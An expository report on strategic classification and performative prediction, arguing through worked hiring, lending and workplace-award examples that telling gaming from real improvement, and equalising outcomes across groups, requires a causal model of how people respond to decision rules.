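# Why equalising outcomes across groups requires a causal model of how people respond to decision rules

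## What happens when people respond to the rule that judges them?

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies often use a fixed rule to turn recorded facts about a person into a score, then accept or reject the person based on that score. People who know the rule can change those facts beforehand. Computer scientists call the study of such situations strategic classification, which draws on machine learning, game theory and causal inference. Much of this work is about how accurate a rule stays once people react to it. Newer work is about whether people end up more skilled or better able to repay a loan, and whether groups that started out unequal end up equal.

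Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a hiring example that is used throughout this report. A software company filters applicants for engineering jobs with an automatic score, which depends partly on their contributions to open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and help to write). Some applicants realise this and polish their résumés or put more energy into open source. The applicants are the *agents*, which in economics means people who choose what to do, and the company is the *decision-maker*. The facts it records about an applicant are her *features*, X. Her skill as an engineer, which the company cares about but cannot see directly, is the *outcome*, Y. The published formula that turns features into a score or decision is the *decision rule*, f, and whatever an agent changes in reaction to it is her *adaptation*.

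In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) write about equating "response distributions" between two groups. "Response" here means the outcome, such as skill or productivity, which statisticians also call the "response variable". It does not mean how people react to a rule.

### How an agent chooses

Adaptation takes time, money or effort, and researchers usually assume that each agent weighs this cost against the value of a better score. If an agent with features x takes action a, her features become x + a, her score becomes f(x + a), and the action has cost c(a; x). Her *best response* is the action that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x).

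As an invented example, suppose the company awards two points per contribution, so f(x) = 2x, and the effort of making *a* extra contributions is equivalent to losing a²/4 points. An applicant with 10 contributions who makes no more has 20 points. If she makes four more, she scores 28, or 24 after subtracting the effort. Making three or five more would leave her with 23.75, so four is her best response. It is also everyone else's, because each extra contribution earns two points wherever an applicant starts. If the company awarded θ points per contribution, everyone would add 2θ contributions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the same combination of linear benefit and quadratic penalty to simulate loan applicants, who shift each feature they can control in proportion to the weight the bank puts on it.

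A pass-or-fail rule produces a different pattern. Suppose the company invites everyone with at least 15 contributions, and an invitation is worth two points more than a rejection. An applicant with 13 contributions can reach 15 at a cost of 1, so she does. For an applicant with 12, the cost is 2.25, which exceeds the two points she would gain, so she stays where she is. Only applicants just below the threshold react, and they all move to exactly 15. This is the agent model in *Strategic Classification* (2015), the paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues that gave the field its name. A rejected agent moves if she can reach an accepted position at a cost below 2, and otherwise does nothing.

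How much people respond depends heavily on the cost function. If the cost in the first example were halved, everyone would add eight contributions instead of four. Miller and colleagues relax one part of the assumption by requiring, for their main results, only that agents secure some fixed fraction of the best net benefit available to them. This allows for people who choose a little carelessly, but it does not help a company that has the costs wrong.

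### Two causal models of the same applicants

The agent model predicts that applicants will make four more contributions, but not whether those contributions will make them better engineers. Miller and colleagues point out that the link between contributions and skill has two possible explanations. One, which this report calls the practice model, is that people learn by writing open-source code, so contributions build skill (X → Y). The other, the signal model, is that skilled engineers are more likely to contribute, so skill leads to contributions (Y → X). Extra contributions raise skill only under the practice model.

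A *structural causal model* is an exact way to write down such an explanation. The wider tradition of causal modelling goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Each variable has one equation, which computes it from its direct causes plus a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The equations work like instructions in a computer program, where the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so they can't be rearranged as in ordinary algebra.

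For the hiring case, with U and V as independent noise terms that average zero, the two models could be:

- Practice model: X = 10 + U, then Y = 40 + X/2 + V.
- Signal model: Y = 45 + U, then X = Y − 35 + V.

Under both models, applicants average 10 contributions and a skill of 45. If the noise is normally distributed, with variances of 16 and 4 for U and V in the practice model and 8 and 8 in the signal model, the two models generate exactly the same joint distribution of contributions and skill. A company therefore couldn't learn which model is true from records of past applicants, however many it collected.

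The two models' predictions differ when somebody changes a variable. An *intervention* replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If everyone's contributions are set to 14, written X := 14, average skill becomes 40 + 7 = 47 under the practice model. Under the signal model it stays at 45, because X does not appear in the equation for Y. Without the intervention, applicants who have 14 contributions average 47 under both models.

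A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened to particular people, given what is already known about them. For example, we can ask how skilled an applicant with 10 contributions and a skill of 48 would be if she had made 14 contributions. We first recover her noise terms from the facts. Under the practice model, 48 = 40 + 5 + V, so her V is 3, which means she is three points more skilled than her record would suggest. We then set X to 14, hold her noise fixed, and recompute her skill as 40 + 7 + 3 = 50. Under the signal model, her skill remains 48.

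| Question | Practice model | Signal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill of applicants who happen to have 14 contributions | 47 | 47 |
| Average skill if everyone's contributions were set to 14 | 47 | 45 |
| Skill of the applicant with 10 contributions and skill 48, had she made 14 | 50 | 48 |

Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causation has three rungs: observation, intervention and counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that each rung requires data or assumptions beyond those of the rung below. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that these extra assumptions must rest partly on knowledge from outside the data, because a sample alone cannot establish that a causal claim is valid.

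Adaptation belongs on the top rung of the causal ladder because an agent looks at her own features before she decides what to do. The company cannot see her skill, so Miller and colleagues condition only on her features. They write the outcome after adaptation as Y with the subscript X := Δ(x, f), evaluated for people with X = x, where Δ(x, f) is the agent's features after her best response. For applicants who go from 14 contributions to 18, average skill rises from 47 to 49 under the practice model and stays at 47 under the signal model. Someone who ignored their starting point and computed only the effect of X := 18 in the signal model would get 45, and would wrongly conclude that the extra work had lowered their skill.

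### From one applicant to a population

In the literature, *ex ante* means before agents adapt to a rule and *ex post* means after. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the *distribution map*, a function that links the two. It gives the joint distribution of features and outcomes that would result from each rule the decision-maker might choose. In the hiring case, a rule that awards θ points per contribution moves the average number of contributions from 10 to 10 + 2θ under both models. Average skill moves from 45 to 45 + θ under the practice model but stays at 45 under the signal model. So two companies with identical records, identical applicant costs and the same rule could still end up with applicant pools that differ in average skill.

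Perdomo and colleagues suggest that readers who know causal inference think of the map as the result of an intervention that sets the rule's parameters in an underlying causal graph. They generally assume that the decision-maker does not know the map. They also assume that a rule always leads to the same population, whatever rules came before it. That is a strong simplification for something as slow as learning a trade. Somerstep and colleagues defend it by treating the ex post population as a long-run state. As old workers retire, new ones decide how much to invest in their skills based on the current hiring policy, and over a long period the labour force settles. Somerstep and colleagues give each group g its own map, D(f, g), and mark ex post quantities with a prime, so Y′ is the outcome after adaptation.

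The distribution map can represent any causal model, but researchers in strategic classification have usually assumed one in which people's responses don't affect their outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues, who note this convention, describe the standard procedure as drawing a person with features x and outcome y, replacing x with her best response, and leaving y unchanged. In the hiring case, this means assuming the signal model.

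### Gaming, improvement and performative prediction

The convention made sense for the problems researchers started with. Early work dealt with spammers and network intruders, and modelled the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, in 2011, with one of the first versions built on a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a move and the other then responds. They were also motivated by spam filtering. Hardt and colleagues applied the idea to students, patients and job seekers. They argued that zero-sum games suit such people badly, since a good student's admission to a good college benefits both sides.

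Hardt and colleagues begin with a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to select pupils. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues called this gaming and tied it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a goal. They model it as a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a classifier and the other, Contestant, responds by changing features. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose final classification matches the true label of their original features, so no change Contestant makes can count as real improvement. That is right for unread books, but it may be quite wrong for open-source code, since writing it could make someone a better programmer.

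In this setting they found an efficient, near-optimal method for Jury when costs have a simple "separable" form, as with the price of extra books, and proved that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, in the same game, even a *locally* optimal classifier, which need not be the best overall, is hard to compute in the worst case.

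Other researchers objected to the aim itself. A decision-maker who expects gaming can protect accuracy by raising the bar, but Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, showed that this benefits the institution at the expense of the people it classifies. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, argued that some of what the field had called gaming is self-improvement. A student can prepare for a test by studying as well as by cheating, and a rule that nobody can influence removes the reason to do either. They therefore asked which grading rules would lead people to direct their effort where the evaluator wants it. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, sought to maximise the population's overall quality. Miller and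 colleagues replied that this newer work implicitly depends on causal knowledge. Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator, for instance, already knows which kinds of effort lead to improvement.

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues extended the setting to include any *performative* prediction, meaning one that changes the thing it predicts when someone acts on it. Strategic classification is a special case. If a bank judges a borrower risky and charges her a high interest rate, she becomes more likely to default, even though she has manipulated nothing. For this reason, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, dispute that the field merely repackages Goodhart's law.

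Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so make itself inaccurate. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can account for its own effect. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast will be correct after it is published. But a correct forecast can still be bad for the person it concerns, as it would be for the bank's borrower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can do well. *Learning* means fitting the population as it is, and *steering* means moving the population to a state where errors are smaller. Neither guarantees that anyone's skill or finances improve.

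A company that wants to make engineers better, as well as predict who is already good, has to choose its hiring rule with that aim. Somerstep and colleagues set a harder goal, which is to bring two groups with different starting points to the same distribution of outcomes. They acknowledge that their approach also involves causal modelling, for which they use models of the labour market. In the hiring example, past records and a correct cost function are not enough even to raise outcomes, because both would be the same under the practice model and the signal model. What else must a decision-maker know to raise outcomes, or to make them equal between groups?

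## When does a rule improve people, and when is it only gamed?

To find out whether a hiring rule made applicants better engineers, we have to compare their skill after adapting with the skill they would have had otherwise. Miller and colleagues define the *improvement* that a rule f brings about as the average of this difference:

I(f) = E[Y′] − E[Y]

Y′ is again the outcome after adaptation, here for the same people with their noise terms unchanged. Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. They also define improvement for an individual with original features x as I(f; x) = E[Y′ | X = x] − E[Y | X = x].

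When the company awards two points per contribution, every applicant makes four more contributions, so both quantities equal 2 under the practice model and 0 under the signal model. The pass-or-fail rule, which invites everyone with at least 15 contributions, affects applicants less evenly. Under the practice model, an applicant with 13 contributions makes two more to reach 15 and gains one point of skill, while an applicant with 12 makes no more and gains nothing. If contributions follow the normal distribution used earlier, about 19% of applicants make more contributions, and I(f) is only about 0.15.

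Improvement is a counterfactual quantity because nobody can observe both Y and Y′ for the same person. It also depends on who responds. Suppose the company ran an experiment that set the contributions of randomly chosen applicants to 15. Under the practice model, their skill would rise by 2.5 points on average. The applicants who move to 15 voluntarily gain only about 0.8 points, because they start closer to it. Statisticians call the average effect among people who actually receive a treatment the *effect of treatment on the treated*. Miller and colleagues compare improvement to this quantity, with exposure to the rule as the treatment.

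Even the individual version, I(f; x), averages over everyone with the same recorded features. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, ask whether a loan applicant would repay if she raised her salary, given a socioeconomic status the bank does not observe. The answer could differ between two applicants with the same salary, but I(f; x) would be the same for both.

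### One rule, three sets of costs

It is tempting to think that a rule is gamed whenever it scores something that does not cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables, which they leave abstract. Let X be how much an applicant practises programming, Y her skill, and Z her result on the company's coding test, each measured relative to the average:

- X = U_X
- Y = X + U_Y
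- Z = Y + U_Z

The three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Practice raises skill and skill raises test results, but a better test result does not raise skill. The company bases its score only on the test result, so f = Z.

An applicant can change her practice by a_X and her test result by a_Z. The cost is quadratic, with a symmetric matrix C that has determinant 1:

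cost = ½(C11·a_X² + 2·C12·a_X·a_Z + C22·a_Z²), where C11·C22 − C12² = 1

C11 and C22 determine what each change costs by itself. C12 determines how making one change affects the cost of the other. The applicant maximises a_Z minus the cost, and setting the two derivatives to zero gives:

- C11·a_X + C12·a_Z = 0
- C12·a_X + C22·a_Z = 1

The first equation gives a_X = −C12·a_Z/C11. Substituting this into the second gives a_Z·(C11·C22 − C12²)/C11 = 1. Since the determinant is 1, a_Z = C11 and a_X = −C12. Skill changes one for one with practice and does not depend on the test result, so I(f) = −C12.

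| C11, C12, C22 | Change in practice | Change in test result | Cost to the applicant | Change in skill, I(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 1 | +1 | +2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | −1 | +2 | 1 | −1 |

With C12 = −1, raising the test result by two points costs 2 if practice stays the same, but only 1 if the applicant also practises one unit more. These costs would arise if extra practice also raised the test result. The applicant would then earn one of her two points by practising and the other by memorising old test questions, at a cost of 0.5 each. Miller and colleagues call this *complementarity*, a term from the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. Complementarity allows a company to make people more skilled by rewarding something that has no effect on skill.

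With C12 = 0, practising more does not make the test easier to pass, so applicants only memorise. With C12 = 1, practising makes memorising harder, as it would if both drew on the same limited hours. Cutting practice by one unit then halves the cost of raising the test result by two points, so the rule makes applicants less skilled.

The company would see test results rise by two points whether skill went up or down. Neither its records from before the rule nor a correct list of causal features would help it tell the three cases apart, because the equations for X, Y and Z are the same in all of them. The effect on skill changed in the earlier comparison of the practice and signal models, where only the causal model differed, and it changes again here, where only the costs differ. A company therefore has to know both the causal model and the costs. Scoring practice directly would raise skill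 by 1 under all three matrices, but the company would have to observe practice, and rules restricted to causal features have other problems.

### What a "true qualification function" assumes

Many researchers have avoided explicit causal models by assuming a *qualification function*, h, which gives the true quality of anyone with features x. Miller and colleagues find this assumption in work by Hardt and colleagues, Haghtalab and colleagues, and others. It seems modest because, in the hiring example, the company could estimate h(x) = 40 + x/2 from its records. This is the average skill of applicants with x contributions under both the practice model and the signal model.

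The assumption becomes strong when somebody applies h to a person who has changed her features. If the company says that an applicant who went from 14 contributions to 18 now has a skill of h(18) = 49, it assumes that contributions cause skill and that two people with the same features always have the same skill. Miller and colleagues therefore describe a qualification function as the strongest possible causal model, in which the features cause the outcome without noise. Hardt and colleagues avoid the causal assumption in their game because they judge each person by the true label of her original features.

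Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, keep the causal assumption but drop the one about noise. They assume that the share of people with features x who have a good outcome, P(Y = 1 | X = x), remains correct after people change their features. They present this as a way to avoid specifying a causal graph or a list of improvable features, since either requires knowledge that decision-makers often lack. But the assumption is itself causal, because it treats each feature's entire observed association with the outcome as a causal effect. They also assume that a good outcome never becomes less likely as a feature rises, and they consider only rules that give no feature a negative weight. People then respond only by raising features, so no rule in their model can make the average outcome worse, which excludes the third matrix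 above.

Shrivastava and colleagues say that their assumption suits features such as skill investments and substantive credentials better than mere signals. The two kinds of feature are hard to tell apart. In Góis and colleagues' loan example, income may affect repayment, while education may predict it only because socioeconomic status influences both. If a borrower takes a course to get a loan, Shrivastava and colleagues' assumption implies that the course makes her more likely to repay, but Góis and colleagues' graph implies that it doesn't.

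The choice also affects where the threshold should be. For a single feature, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the most accurate threshold is lowest if nobody reacts, highest if people react and every change is cosmetic, and somewhere between the two (or equal to one of them) if changes bring real improvement. A bank that mistook cosmetic changes for real improvement could set its threshold too low, and the opposite mistake could make it too high.

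### An attendance award that lowered productivity

Miller and colleagues mention rewards for punctuality as an incentive that sounds plausible but failed in practice. Their source, *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016), is a field study of a company that ran five industrial laundry plants in the Midwestern United States. One plant introduced a perfect attendance award for workers who arrived on time and had no unexcused absences for a month. Managers recognised the qualifying workers at a monthly plant-wide meeting and gave one of them, drawn at random, a $75 gift card (Nightingale, 2016, *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity*). The programme lasted a little under a year. According to Roberto (2013), in *The dark side of employee awards*, senior executives ended it because they felt it rewarded behaviour the company should expect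 anyway.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at the award plant with the change at the other four over the same period. Workers who had often been late became more punctual, but only while they were still eligible for the award, and some called in sick to stay eligible. Workers whose attendance had been excellent became less punctual once they were ineligible. Workers with above-average attendance before the programme also became 8% less efficient at their daily laundry tasks, which the award did not cover. Overall, the award reduced the plant's daily productivity by 1.4%.

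The averages in the *Online Appendix for "Motivational Spillovers from Awards"* (2016) show how a manager could have missed this. Workers at the award plant went from arriving 2.6 minutes early to 3.6 minutes early, while those at the other plants went from 2.1 minutes early to 1.5. Average efficiency at the award plant barely changed, from 122.1 to 122.9, so a manager who looked only at that plant would have seen better timekeeping and steady output. At the other plants, efficiency rose from 110.0 to 122.3. The raw difference between these changes overstates the effect of the award, because observations from the other plants fell by more than 40% between the two periods and the workers may have differed. But it does show why a rule's effect has to be measured against what would have happened without the rule.

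The evidence comes from one plant, which chose to adopt the award, and the appendix's averages for it are based on about 33 observations. The attendance results look fairly solid. When the researchers reran the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen groups in place of the award plant, they found effects significant at the 5% level in 2% to 4% of runs, about what chance would produce. The explanation for the lost productivity is less certain. Gubler and colleagues attribute it to resentment among conscientious workers, who had previously received nothing for the same behaviour. The usual agent model leaves out such resentment. It predicts that a worker who is always on time will carry on as before, because she can qualify for the award without extra effort.

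### What the average hides

If productivity is the outcome, the attendance award has a negative I(f), so by Miller and colleagues' formal definition it incentivised gaming. That label fits poorly, because the workers stopped trying. Elsewhere in the paper, Miller and colleagues informally describe gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome. Their formal definition is wider because it covers every rule whose I(f) is zero or less, including a rule that nobody responds to. It also puts the second and third matrices in the same category, although one leaves skill unchanged and the other lowers it. Reporting the size and sign of I(f) is therefore more informative, and the word *gaming* is better kept for adaptation that raises the score without raising the outcome.

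Even when the average improvement is positive, some people may end up worse off. If a rule raises the skill of 80% of applicants by two points and lowers the skill of the rest by three, I(f) is 1. The individual version would reveal the harm only if the two groups differed in some recorded feature. I(f) also leaves out the burden of adapting. With the first matrix, each applicant gains one point of skill but bears a burden equivalent to one point of score, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she values skill.

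People can also improve and game at the same time. Under the first matrix, skill rises by 1 and the test result by 2, so a test that was accurate on average before the rule now overstates applicants' skill by a point. Shrivastava and colleagues' model mixes the two differently. Suppose 40% of people with a borrower's original features repay, and 55% of people with her new features do. In their model, a borrower who would have defaulted before has a 25% chance (0.15/0.60) of now repaying. The other 75% of these borrowers have better features but would still default.

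For a lender, this mixture may matter more than the average. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers agents who can both game and improve, and replaces the goal of maximising total improvement with that of approving as many good loans as possible and few bad ones. It proves that, in the setting it studies, some linear rule classifies everyone correctly and leads everyone who can improve to become qualified. Accuracy and improvement therefore need not conflict, but a positive I(f) does not guarantee accurate lending decisions.

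### Is "gaming" just the decision-maker's word?

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling something gaming often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite the sociologist Malte Ziewitz, who did fieldwork among British consultants hired to raise websites' search rankings. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises his argument with the case of JC Penney. In 2011 The New York Times revealed that the retailer had climbed Google's results by having many irrelevant pages link to its site. Google treated this as cheating and pushed the site down. Yet the consultants' whole trade is changing websites so that an algorithm ranks them higher, and Google decides which changes are acceptable. Ziewitz concludes that people who face such systems work in a moral grey area, which the phrase "gaming the system" conceals.

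In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned the "Twitter algorithm" and analysed a sample of 718. Some users had noticed that replying to a politician's tweet, even to condemn it, helped to spread it, so they urged each other to post screenshots instead. Burrell and colleagues call this *control*, meaning purposeful influence over a system, and argue that people have a legitimate interest in it whether or not the platform approves.

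Companies also use the word "gaming" inconsistently. In *From threat to opportunity*, Sax and Wang (2025) observe that firms cite the risk of gaming as a reason to keep their algorithms secret, and then sell advice on how to do better under them. One of their two main examples is the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States. Its owner sells a $19.95 report on how the score works, including the fact that payment history accounts for 35% of it. Sax and Wang call selling such advice "gaming-the-system-as-a-service", where gaming means strategically influencing a system to get a better result than its design intended.

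The causal definition gives a different and more useful answer here. If a customer starts paying her bills on time after reading the report, and this habit makes her more likely to repay her next loan, she has improved. If she asks for a higher credit limit and this changes only her score, she has gamed it. Neither verdict depends on her motives or FICO's opinion of her. The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky drew essentially the same distinction in 2018. Burrell and colleagues report that Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as altering a proxy without changing what it stands for, so paying off debt is a way to control a credit score without gaming it.

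This reply works only once somebody, usually the decision-maker, has chosen the outcome. If Twitter wants to measure how much attention a post attracts, users who share screenshots are hiding some of it, but they are correcting an error if Twitter wants to measure how much people value the post. The definition also does not settle whether gaming is wrong. Bambauer and Zarsky say that the motives of people who game a system range "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". Gaming can also hurt the people who do it, as when a borrower obtains a loan she can't repay. Góis and colleagues take such long-term harm into account and find that borrowers can be better off with a bank that anticipates their behaviour, provided that some of the features they can change affect repayment.

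Bambauer and Zarsky add that some groups are less able or willing to game than others, partly because gaming takes knowledge and time. A company that judged its progress by test results alone could therefore see a gap between two groups close or open even though nobody's skill had changed.

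## Why is accurate prediction not enough?

A company that wants better engineers might start by making its score as accurate as possible. Suppose it measures contributions X and skill Y on scales where each has mean 0 and variance 1. Both follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.5. A practice model and a signal model both fit this description, with independent normal noise terms U (variance 1) and V (variance 0.75):

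- Practice world: X = U, then Y = 0.5X + V.
- Signal world: Y = U, then X = 0.5Y + V.

Like the earlier pair of models, the two worlds produce identical data. In both, the best prediction of an applicant's skill is 0.5x, with an average squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for predicting average skill for everybody. But if every applicant's contributions rose by one unit, average skill would rise by 0.5 in the practice world and stay the same in the signal world.

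The 0.5 in the predictor describes a difference between people, and it is also the effect of contributing more only in the practice world. If an unrecorded factor, such as enthusiasm for computers, affects both contributions and skill, the same data could even come from a world where extra contributions lower skill, perhaps by taking time away from harder work.

### Retraining on fresh data

The natural reply is that the company trained its predictor on applicants who had not yet reacted to it, so it should collect new data and train again. Many companies do this routinely. Perdomo and colleagues call the procedure *repeated risk minimisation*, where "risk" means average prediction error. In each round, the company finds the rule with the smallest error on the population that the previous rule produced:

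θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the rule's parameters, Z for a person's features and outcome, and D for the distribution map.

Suppose that in both worlds, making *a* extra units of contributions takes an applicant effort equivalent to a²/2 points of score. Under the rule 0.5x, everyone's best response is to add 0.5 units. In the practice world, average skill rises by 0.25, as the rule predicts, and retraining returns the same rule. In the signal world, skill stays the same, so the rule overrates everyone by 0.25 and its error rises to about 0.81. Retraining corrects this by subtracting 0.25 from every score. Applicants still gain half a point per unit, so they keep adding 0.5 units, and further retraining changes nothing.

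| | Practice world | Signal world |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| Change in average contributions | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in average skill | +0.25 | 0 |
| Rule after retraining | 0.5x | 0.5x − 0.25 |
| Average squared error after retraining | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both companies end up with equally accurate rules that need no further correction, but only one has better engineers. In the signal world, applicants are worse off than before. Each puts in effort equivalent to 0.125 points and has the same score as at the start, yet anyone who stopped would lose 0.25. The company could use the 0.25 correction as a clue to which world it is in, and some methods do learn about causes by varying the rule. But a company that looks only at accuracy will ignore the clue, because retraining has removed the error.

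### Stable rules and optimal rules

A rule is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. Such a rule has the smallest possible error on the population it produces. A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would have a smaller error when each is judged on the population it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other, and that stability is much easier to check. A company can test for stability with data from the one rule it is using, but to establish optimality it has to know how people would respond to all the others.

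Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal rules with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a bank with two equally common kinds of borrower, strong (x = 1) and weak (x = −1). The bank predicts that a borrower will repay with probability 0.5 + θx. It charges more to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them less likely to repay, so the true probability is 0.5 + (μ + εθ)x. Here μ measures how much the two kinds would differ regardless of the prediction, and ε measures how strongly predictions affect repayment. The stable rule has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal rule has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

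If μ and ε are both 0.2, a bank that trained on records from before it used predictions would choose θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining would then raise θ to 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25.

| Rule | Predicted repayment (strong, weak) | Actual repayment (strong, weak) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records, θ = 0.2 | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
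| Optimal, θ = 0.33 | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

The stable rule predicts both repayment rates exactly. The optimal rule gets them wrong but has a smaller error, because its exaggerated predictions widen the gap between the two groups' repayment rates, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. As the bank moves from the first rule in the table to the third, its predictions improve and weak borrowers default more often, but half of all borrowers repay under every rule. This is an example of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

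Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly if a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the population, and if the loss function is smooth and *strongly convex* (curved enough to have one clear minimum). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. When they hold, stable and optimal rules lie close together, which is useful to a bank that wants accurate predictions. But the loss in these theorems measures prediction error, so the theorems don't show whether borrowers become any better at repaying.

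### What adaptation does to the data

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) explains why the rule needed correcting in one world and not in the other by distinguishing two kinds of shift. Adaptation always changes the distribution of features, p(x). It may also change the relation between features and outcomes, p(y | x), the probability of each outcome among people with features x.

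If a rule uses only non-causal features, both p(x) and p(y | x) change. People change their x without changing their outcomes, so a given x no longer predicts the same outcome. In the signal world, applicants with x = 1 had an average skill of 0.5 before the rule and have 0.25 after it. If a rule uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unobserved causes of the outcome, only p(x) changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. In the practice world, applicants with x = 1 have an average skill of 0.5 both before and after the rule. The old relation between x and the outcome still holds, although the company may have few records of people with x values as extreme as those applicants now reach.

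A rule can violate independence from unobserved causes even when people change only causal features. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Half of the applicants for a programming job have a degree. Applicants also have different levels of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the company cannot see. Degree holders are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and everyone else needs more than 0.55, so a degree helps applicants qualify. The company also records whether applicants are active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. All degree holders are active, but among the others only the qualified are.

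The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. That includes all degree holders, of whom 55% are qualified, and all active applicants without a degree. It rejects inactive applicants without a degree. If these rejected applicants then earn degrees, about 18% of them become qualified (those whose autonomy lies between 0.45 and 0.55). The company cannot distinguish the new degree holders from the original ones. Once the new holders make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of all degree holders are qualified, so the retrained rule rejects everyone with a degree, including those who became qualified by earning one. König and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in some common models, such as linear ones with additive noise, as long as people change only causes of the outcome.

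Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested how much these shifts matter, using two public datasets. The original features were real, but the researchers simulated how people would respond, with costs that led about half of them to move in the first round. They also decided which features were causal, and used a function fitted to the data to generate each person's outcome after adaptation. Methods that retrained had ten rounds in which to do so. The results for a card fraud dataset, averaged over 15 random splits of the data, were:

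| Method | Accuracy | People who changed features | Net share whose outcome improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once on old data | 66.7% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Retrain repeatedly | 75.8% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| Anticipate adaptation, but treat it all as gaming | 78.4% | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Anticipate adaptation and its effect on outcomes | 87.8% | 60.1% | 12.2% |

Repeated retraining recovered nine points of accuracy but led almost nobody to improve. The method in the last row was also designed to maximise accuracy, and it produced improvement as a by-product, because a rule that leads people to become qualified, and then accepts them, makes correct predictions. The researchers designed the task to offer this opportunity, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real lending or fraud detection. Improving also placed a heavy burden on the people who did it. Their average welfare, meaning the benefit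 of their decisions minus the burden of adapting, was −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.06 under repeated retraining.

The second dataset, on spam, was designed so that increasing one causal feature made a good outcome more likely within the range of the original data, but less likely beyond it. The method that treated all adaptation as gaming encouraged people to go beyond that range. The method's estimate of its accuracy was 91.2%, but its true accuracy was 84.0%, and 7.2% of people went from a good outcome to a bad one. Repeated retraining also worsened outcomes, by a net 2.1 percentage points.

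### Advice for people who were rejected

The difference between predicting accurately and helping people improve is most visible when a decision-maker tells rejected applicants what to change. Computer scientists call such advice *algorithmic recourse*. The simplest kind, a *counterfactual explanation*, identifies the smallest change in features that would reverse the decision. *Causal recourse* also takes into account how features affect each other, for instance that a better job raises both income and savings, but it still aims to reverse the decision. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) instead proposed advice that aims to make the person likely to be qualified. Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but she is just as infectious as before.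 Improvement-focused advice would be to get vaccinated.

König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice in simulations. In one, about programmers, experience and education raise skill, which in turn affects GitHub activity. The two kinds of advice aimed at acceptance told people to polish their GitHub profiles. Everyone who followed this advice was accepted by the original rule, but essentially none became skilled. With improvement-focused advice, between 93% and 98% became skilled and a similar share were accepted. Following it also took far more effort, about 11 units at the strictest setting compared with about 0.1 for causal recourse. The researchers chose these effort values themselves, so the hundredfold gap is an assumption, though a degree surely takes more effort than a few extra commits.

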